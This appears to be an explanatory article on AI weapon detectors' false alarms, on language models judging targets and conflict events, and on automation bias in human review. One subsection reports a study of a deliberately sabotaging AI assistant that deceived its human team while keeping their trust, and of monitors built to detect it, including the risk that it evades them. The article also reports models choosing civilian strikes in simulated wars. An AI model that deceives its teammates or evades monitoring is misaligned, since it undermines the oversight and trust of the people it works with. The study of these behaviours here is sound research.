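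Some weapon detectors, such as Omnilert's, search camera footage for visible guns. Others, such as Evolv's, scan people at an entrance for hidden weapons. Both recognise objects rather than intent, and a search usually shows whether an alarm was right. No false alarm by either company's system appears to have led to a death. The danger is that police responding to a false alarm expect a gunman and may shoot someone who runs or reaches into a pocket.

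### The alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert's software examines footage from more than 7,000 cameras in the county's schools. When the estimated chance of a gun reaches a threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the image (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). They can forward it to the school district, whose safety team decides whether to call the police.

Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating Doritos with three friends while they waited for a lift home from football practice. According to a lawsuit that the four later filed, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Omnilert's monitors thought the image looked like a gun and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the order of events:

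| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Reviewers had therefore cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it and 17 minutes before the police arrived. In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the students say that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. They say one officer told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

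An Omnilert spokesperson defended the company's reviewers to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The spokesperson attributed the mistake to the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it, and said most people would still think the image showed a gun. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Several of the officers also thought it looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy.

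Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert. He was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Omnilert sells the software as an object detector, but its output seems to have depended partly on his pose, which is weaker evidence of a gun than a gun's shape.

The inspector general found no racial bias, according to The Banner, because the software does not consider race or gender. This is weak evidence because a classifier can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, for example if cameras capture less detail on darker skin. Testing for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. Allen is Black, and his grandfather also asks whether the principal would have reported white students, which testing the software could not answer.

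### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text, which the principal noticed only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the second text.

Under the district's procedures, principals received alerts for information only, and the central safety office decided whether to call the police. The principal's call bypassed that office. By the time the first officer arrived, the alert had become "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", with no mention of the camera software, the review or the cancellation. At least one officer knew that Omnilert was involved, because he mentioned it after the search, but the students say the officers had not seen the cancellation.

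Fifteen people received the original alert, ten of them from the police department. A long list makes it more likely that somebody sees a real gun in time, but also that somebody misses a correction. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 15 people overlooks it is

$1-0.98^{15}\approx 0.26$

compared with about 6% for three people. An alarm needs to reach only one person who will act on it, whereas a cancellation has to reach all of them.

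Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. But he described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he apparently does not count alerts about toys as false positives.

The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another finding, that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Printing "cancelled" across the image would also help, because nobody could then study the supposed gun without seeing the correction. So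 would having police dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a ban on such systems in the county's schools until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Their allegations remain unproven.

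### How often Omnilert is wrong

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. The inspector general's findings are more specific. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than

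$0.04\times0.01=0.0004$

of the original flags, or one in 2,500, led to a justified call to the police.

This only approximates the positive predictive value because, as Matthews points out, some of the other alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert that justified calling the police might also have turned out to be harmless. Even so, real guns were clearly a tiny share of what the software flagged, as expected from the low base rate of guns in schools. The 90% probability that the software reportedly gave the crisp packet is hard to reconcile with these figures, unless most of its other flags had much lower scores.

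Other schools have had similar false alarms. In November 2025, police searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to AI Incident Database's *Omnilert AI Reportedly Triggered False Gun Alert at Parkville High*. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025) reports that the next month, software at a Florida middle school mistook a clarinet for a gun and triggered a lockdown. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off its Wi-AI detector after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Hempfield was one of several schools helping to train Wi-AI, so frequent errors were less surprising than they would be in a finished product.

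The deaths in Omnilert's record followed a false negative, when its system failed to detect a handgun at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. A 17-year-old at the school shot dead a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. A district spokesperson blamed the position of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. A student injured in the attack has sued Omnilert, alleging that it did not adequately disclose such limitations.

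Weapon detectors sometimes find guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of false alarms and the number of guns the system missed.

### Evolv in the New York subway

Evolv's scanner looks like a walk-through metal detector. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to measure the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, and its software is meant to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested it at 20 subway stations over 30 days. City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024) gives the official results: 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns.

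If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms, and the share that found a weapon was

$\dfrac{12}{12+118}\approx 9\%$

None of the alarms led to a gun being found. The police did not say whether any of the knives led to an arrest, so some may have been legal pocketknives.

The police reported a false positive rate of 4.29%, or 118 false alarms in all 2,749 scans. At that rate, scanning all of the subway's more than 3 million daily riders would produce about 129,000 false alarms a day.

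The results do not show how often the scanner misses guns. The miss rate is the share of guns passing through the scanner that it fails to detect, so it is undefined if no rider carried one. If someone did carry a gun through without setting off an alarm, the police would probably never have found out.

If one scanned rider in 10,000 has a gun, even a perfect scanner has a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans, because that is the chance that none of those riders has one. The chance is 87% for a scanner that misses half of all guns and 100% for one that misses them all. Finding no guns therefore barely helps testers tell a good scanner from a useless one. After a run without errors, they can put an upper limit on the share of guns a scanner misses only if they know how many guns passed through it. They could learn far more by carrying test guns through the scanner.

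The trial was also voluntary. Sommerfeldt notes in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* that riders could decline the scan and enter through another turnstile. Anyone carrying a gun had good reason to do so. The police did not disclose how many riders refused, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

The trial's critics and supporters both read too much into the fact that the scanners detected no guns. The Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers for poor New Yorkers, called the trial "objectively a failure", partly for that reason. One of Evolv's early investors called it a success in which "zero guns" had got through. Donald Maye of IPVM, a group that tests surveillance equipment, said he would have expected more false alarms because riders carry so many metal objects. He suggested that the police may have chosen a low sensitivity,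 which would make the scanners more likely to miss some weapons. Evolv's chief executive had told investors months earlier that subways were not a good place for the technology.

### The FTC's action against Evolv

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of falsely claiming in its marketing that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, which someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, as Gizmodo also reports. On other occasions, Evolv's scanners missed an off-duty police officer's gun and flagged a student's lunchbox.

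Evolv advertised a test by a sports security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Evolv helped to design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report. If so, schools that relied on the report had incomplete information about the product.

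Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect in December 2024. It bars Evolv from making claims about detection or false alarms without competent and reliable evidence. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, but imposed no fine.

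### When a false alarm is worth the cost

Omnilert argues that detecting a gun before the first shot gives a school more time to respond, and that human reviewers can discard false alarms. After the Kenwood incident, Baltimore County's superintendent said the program had done "what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert for people to check.

Some of Evolv's customers also value deterrence. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that a Utah district called the scanners an "effective deterrent" and said fewer students had brought weapons to school since their introduction. That may be true, but the scanners would find few weapons whether they deterred students from bringing them or failed to detect them, so the district would need other evidence, such as random searches by hand, to tell which was happening.

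Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on what the response costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the harm that responding to a real gun prevents, and $C$ the harm that responding to a harmless object causes. On average, a response does more good than harm if $pL>(1-p)C$, or

$p>\dfrac{C}{C+L}$

If asking someone to look at an image causes a loss of a thousandth of $L$, it is worth doing when the chance of a gun exceeds about 0.1%. If sending armed police causes a loss of a tenth of $L$, the chance must exceed about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a school might reasonably accept thousands of false alarms that only a reviewer sees, but very few that bring the police.

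At Kenwood, the reviewers quickly did what the vendors' argument depends on them doing. A call to the safety office would probably have prevented the police response, but a principal who believes there is a gunman outside has reason not to wait for an answer. According to the inspector general's report, the principal did try to contact safety staff, though published accounts do not make clear whether this was before or after the call to the school's police officer.

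## Language models asked to judge targets, attacks and teammates

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can answer almost any question about a patrol report, an intercepted message or the record of a conversation, including whether somebody is hostile, whereas a weapon detector searches for one kind of object. Armies already use such models to summarise intelligence, as the US military reportedly used Claude in the Iran campaign.

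### One model, many classifiers

Unlike an ordinary detector, a language model has no fixed list of categories. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. To use it as a classifier, somebody writes instructions, called a prompt, that describe the categories, and then adds the report. The software calculates

$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt},\ \text{report})$

for the possible answers and usually picks one partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the second time.

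The prompt is therefore part of the classifier. If an army measures the error rate with one prompt and then rewrites a sentence in it, that rate may no longer hold, even though the model's weights are the same.

In return, the model can use written evidence that an image detector cannot, such as the website of the school in Minab.

### Choosing targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of an air war among six fictional countries, 30 with each of three language models. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries. On each of 14 turns, every country received a summary of what the others had done, then chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were attacks: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and ports, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital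 or a refugee camp.

Every model chose some civilian targets:

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Civilian strikes per simulation that had any | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 4.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 5.2 | 17.4 |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. The list named the targets, so a model that attacked the refugee camp had not mistaken it for a base. Such an attack differs from the errors in Minab and over Kuwait, and better recognition would not prevent it.

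The models largely avoided civilian targets. In each simulation, six countries each took three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices. Random choices would have produced 42 civilian strikes.

The civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini's simulations averaged 0.9 each, but only 17% had any. If the strikes had been independent, $1-e^{-0.9}\approx59\%$ of the simulations would have had at least one. The models differed in how often they attacked any civilian target, but once one country had done so, about four more attacks followed on average, whichever model was in control. Each country may have been responding to the earlier attacks in its summary, or some simulations may have become more violent than others.

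Civilian strikes became more frequent as the simulations went on. Drinkall assigned each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks of the same kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test limited to a single decision would not show these increases.

Thirty simulations per model give only rough rates. The 95% interval for Gemini's share of simulations with a civilian strike runs from 7% to 34%, and Llama's from 49% to 81%. The difference between those two models is too large to be due to chance. But Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are attacks may have encouraged violence. No officers played the same scenario, so it is unknown whether people would have done better.

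### Battles and attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested a task closer to ordinary classification. They gave models short written descriptions of 1,000 events in Nigeria and 1,000 in Cameroon and asked for one of six labels, including "battles" and "violence against civilians". Those two labels roughly match the legal distinction between fighting an enemy and attacking civilians. The correct labels came from ACLED, which records political violence around the world.

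Four of the models were small general-purpose ones that anyone can download. The researchers had trained the other two on 81,104 African events from ACLED, which makes them more like ordinary detectors. These were the results for Cameroon:

| Model | Accuracy over all six labels | Battles labelled as attacks on civilians, out of 339 | Attacks on civilians labelled as battles, out of 362 |
|---|---|---|---|
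| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 35 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 16 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 14 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT (specially trained) | 94.3% | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (specially trained) | 96.4% | 1 | 3 |

Gemma mislabelled 18.29% of the battles as attacks on civilians but never mislabelled an attack on civilians as a battle. A human rights group that relied on it would have wrongly accused fighters of attacking civilians 62 times. The specially trained models did far better, partly because they had learned how ACLED labels events.

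The researchers also changed the wording of the reports. Even edits that should make no difference, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", changed the label 12.2% of the time for reports from Cameroon and 4.4% for those from Nigeria, averaged over all the models. Adding "unprovoked" or "using excessive force" to Nigerian reports changed it about 20% of the time. The highest rate, 66.7% for adding "violating human rights" to reports from Cameroon, comes from only six attempts.

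Some of these changes may be reasonable, since the word "unprovoked" adds information about an attack. But an informer who wants an army to attack a rival could exploit them by adding a word or two to a report, without needing the mathematics behind adversarial camouflage. AfroConfliBERT was much harder to influence, and none of the edits changed its labels for Cameroon.

Asking a model for its reasons would not reliably expose such tricks. When an edit changed Llama's label, the reasons it gave almost always changed too, but they mentioned the edited words only 18% of the time.

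Muki and Owolabi report another bias, which even the specially trained models showed. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA applied the label "violence against civilians" 31.7 percentage points less often to events involving state forces than to events involving other groups. However, this model agreed with ACLED on 97% of the Nigerian events, so most of that gap must already exist in ACLED's labels. Mistral's results are better evidence of bias because, among events that really were violence against civilians, it missed those involving state forces 22.5 percentage points more often than the others.

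### Sending uncertain cases to people

An organisation can still use an unreliable model if it accepts only the labels that come with high confidence and sends the other cases to human reviewers. Muki and Owolabi tried this on the four general-purpose models, with a confidence threshold of 90%. For three of the models, they first recalibrated the confidence scores. The results for Cameroon were:

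| Model | Accuracy with no review | Cases sent to people | Accuracy on the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 58.5% | 72% | 80.3% |
| Llama | 66.5% | 36% | 69.0% |
| Mistral | 69.5% | 47% | 81.1% |
| OLMo | 57.5% | 55% | 77.7% |

The paper concludes that "even the strongest models" need human review of about 47% of cases in Cameroon to keep accuracy above 80%. That figure is for Mistral, the best of the general-purpose models. The specially trained models were right at least 94% of the time without review.

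With Mistral, people would review 470 of every 1,000 events. If they never made a mistake, the overall accuracy would be

$0.53\times0.811+0.47\times1\approx0.90$

The remaining 100 or so errors would all be in cases that nobody reviewed because the model's confidence in them was high. Such errors might be tolerable in a database that staff can correct later, but not in a list of people to attack.

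The method can fail when a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, as Llama's was in Cameroon. Llama sent more than a third of the cases there to people, yet its accuracy on the rest rose by only 2.5 points. In Nigeria, the same model reached 88.8% accuracy while sending only 16% of cases to people. An organisation therefore has to test the threshold in each country, which requires correctly labelled local cases.

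### A saboteur on the team

Testing whether software can detect hostile intent is usually difficult because nobody knows the true intent. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) avoided this problem by using an AI assistant that researchers had programmed to sabotage its team. Each of 25 teams, made up of three people and the assistant, played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant was helpful for the first ten rounds and hostile for the last 15, when it mixed wrong answers with right ones to keep some of the team's trust.

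The researchers then gave language models records of the games, including the players' chat, everyone's answers and how much the players trusted one another, but not the questions. Half of the samples came from the helpful phase and half from the hostile one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Model | Accuracy from ten rounds | Accuracy from five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
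| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% (82.6% after extra training) |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | not reported |

o3 and GPT-4.1 succeeded at the task without special training. GPT-4.1-mini labelled every five-round sample as helpful when the researchers did not ask it to reason first, but it caught up after training on 50 examples.

It is less clear what the models detected. The paper says they could not see the correct answers, but its printed prompt includes the correct answer in the data supplied. A model given the answers could rely partly on counting the assistant's mistakes, which is much easier than inferring intent from behaviour.

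The models failed at judging single rounds. Without extra training, all of them labelled every round as helpful, which the researchers call "benign bias". After training on 50 rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack but also flagged 17.8% of the harmless rounds. The researchers therefore classified the assistant as malicious only after several flagged rounds. Requiring three flagged rounds worked best, with an accuracy of about 78%.

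If the false flags are independent, an honest assistant has an 86% chance of getting at least one in ten rounds and a 26% chance of getting at least three. Over 25 rounds, the chance of getting at least three rises to 85%. Almost every honest assistant will eventually reach any fixed limit on flags, so a monitor that runs for a long time should use the share of flagged rounds instead.

Real saboteurs would also be much rarer than in this test. If one assistant in 100 were malicious, and a model correctly classified 80% of the malicious assistants and 80% of the benign ones, only about 4% of the assistants it flagged would be malicious. A model biased towards judging assistants benign would raise fewer false alarms but miss more saboteurs.

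The saboteur in the experiment was trying to mislead its human teammates and had no reason to hide from a monitor. A saboteur that knew about the monitor might evade it more often, much as language models can disguise written lies. Musaffar and colleagues therefore recommend such monitoring in addition to other safeguards.

### How far the results apply to newer models

By late 2026, the models used in all three studies were well behind the best ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, GPT-4.1 and o3 date from April 2025, and Muki and Owolabi chose small models because they are cheap to run. No one appears to have publicly repeated any of these tests on the strongest current models, so the error rates are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

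Stronger models will probably be better at telling a battle from an attack on civilians, since this mostly requires understanding a short text, and even small models managed it after training. They may also be less sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording.

It is harder to predict whether more capable models would attack fewer civilian targets in a simulated war. The models in Drinkall's simulations chose targets that were clearly labelled as civilian, so greater ability might not change their choices. Those choices depend more on how developers train a model to behave and on the instructions it receives. Saboteurs would also be just as rare, so even a much more accurate monitor could still raise mostly false alarms.

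### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute over whether the military could use Anthropic's model Claude in weapons that need no human approval. The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

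On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy memo requiring the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days.

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He said the department had not accepted an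 offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

The department's reply mainly concerned who should decide. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later took the same position in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He wrote that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

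These arguments are compatible, because the department may be entitled to decide how it fights even if Claude is too unreliable to choose targets. But "any lawful use" would leave the department to judge whether a model was accurate enough, and outsiders have little evidence for checking either side's claims. Anthropic told the department that its view came from training and testing Claude, but Amodei's statement gives no error rates, and none of the three studies tested Claude. The restriction on autonomous weapons also would not have covered a model that only summarises files for people who then approve the targets.

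When Anthropic refused the new terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the designation. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

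On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

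On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. Neither ruling decided whether Claude could select targets reliably.

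Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which also reports that the Pentagon declined to comment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November, so for now the department can still exclude Claude under the law that the appeals court considered.

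## Experiments on people who check a machine's judgement

Armies and companies usually respond to worries about machine error by promising that a person will approve each decision. Witnesses told the US Congress at a hearing in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Psychologists can test how well people check a machine's judgement by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as the planners of the Minab strike may have done. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct advice, is called algorithm aversion.

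### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

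After the participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

| | University students, in a laboratory | US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
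| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Online accuracy fell below 50%, the level of guessing. Most first answers were correct, so most of the robot's objections were wrong, and participants accepted about two-thirds of them. In the other half of the rounds, the robot agreed and participants almost never changed their answers, so accuracy over all rounds fell less, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

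The robot's agreement raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot was no more persuasive than a projected image of it. Online, people changed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box. Labels and scores on an analyst's screen may therefore have a similar effect.

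Holbrook and colleagues describe this as overtrust, but the participants had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless. A partner who was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the students in about four of the 12 rounds, and the robot disagreed in six. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Following a better partner would have been sensible, so their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was better.

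Participants also couldn't look at the missing symbol again, whereas an analyst can usually re-examine a picture or a file. The researchers say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not recruit people with military experience. More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than to change "enemy" to "civilian".

People may also defer less to a machine on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a targeting system mostly answers factual questions, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group, so this scepticism may not help much.

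### Knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from its shape. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

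Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners learn enough to trust AI before they learn enough to recognise its limits. If so, a short course on AI could make reviewers less careful.

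The evidence for this is limited. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because much of the advice was correct. The 16% figure also depends on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence that knowledge helps people use advice well is better. Among participants who had done badly in practice rounds, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with accuracy ranging from about 50% to nearly 70%.

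### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves:

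| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public changed about 12% in both cases.

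Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that both groups often distrusted good advice. That conclusion is doubtful. They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce

$702\times5\times\tfrac{4}{9}=1{,}560$

rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 1,592. Only about half of those rounds should contain a contradiction. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

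The finding about wrong advice is more reliable. Its figures probably also include rounds in which the AI confirmed a participant's mistake, so both groups' rates of being misled after a correct first answer are probably higher than the table shows. But the cadets were more accurate in practice, so they probably started with more correct answers that wrong advice could change, and they still followed it less often.

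It is unclear why they did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they can't prove it. In their model, participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers also say that older officers and people in other military branches may behave differently, and that the experiment could not measure failures to act when a machine raises no alarm.

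The participants in these experiments gave their own answer before receiving advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think first to reduce overtrust, but most of their participants deferred to the machine even after doing so. In many real systems the machine's label comes first, as it did for the Patriot crews in 2003, which may make independent judgement even harder.

### When review reduces errors

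A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also overturn its correct decisions. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

$e(1-c)+(1-e)w$

so review reduces the number of errors only if $ec>(1-e)w$.

Suppose that reviewers catch half of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct decisions. For every 1,000 decisions, the results are:

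| Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The same reviewers remove about a third of the errors when they check a poor machine, but more than double the errors when they check a good one. A better machine makes fewer errors for them to catch and more correct decisions for them to wrongly overturn.

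However, the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If reviewers can only reject proposed strikes, they spare a real target when they overturn a correct decision, but they may save a family when they catch an error. In the last row, review would still be worthwhile if a wrongful strike were at least four times as bad as a missed target.

A high rejection rate does not prove that reviewers are careful. If they rejected half of all proposals at random, the number of wrongful strikes would halve, but the same share of the remaining strikes would be wrongful. Reviewers lower that share only if they reject wrong proposals more often than correct ones. Reviewers who approve everything leave the error rate unchanged, and some officers in Gaza may have approved nearly everything.

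How well reviewers catch errors can also depend on how accurate the machine is. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a machine's error rate fell from 10% to 2%, but reviewers relaxed and caught only a tenth of its errors instead of half, missed errors would fall from 5% to 1.8% of all decisions. The combination would be safer than before, but its safety would depend almost entirely on the machine.

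An organisation can measure $c$ and $w$ by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work. It can't work out either value by counting how many decisions they approve.

### Why a second check may add little

Adding another reviewer seems an obvious remedy. If two analysts each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only

$0.2\times0.2=4\%$

of them. But the general rule is

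$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$

and the second probability can be close to 1 if both analysts use the same data.

Suppose that 15% of the errors are impossible to detect from the file that both analysts read, perhaps because it contains an outdated record. Each analyst misses all of these and about 5.9% of the rest, which still makes 20% in total. The share that both miss is now

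$0.15+0.85\times0.059^2\approx15.3\%$

or nearly four times as many as under independence. Adding 100 more analysts would not bring it below 15%. One person with a different source, such as a recent photograph or a telephone number for the building, could do more.

Even with separate data, a second analyst's judgement may not be independent if they know the first one's conclusion. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had seen the original photographs, but often abandoned a correct answer after hearing another opinion. An organisation that wants two independent judgements should therefore hide the first until the second analyst has recorded an answer, then investigate any disagreement instead of asking one analyst to defer to the other.

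### The Kabul strike of August 2021

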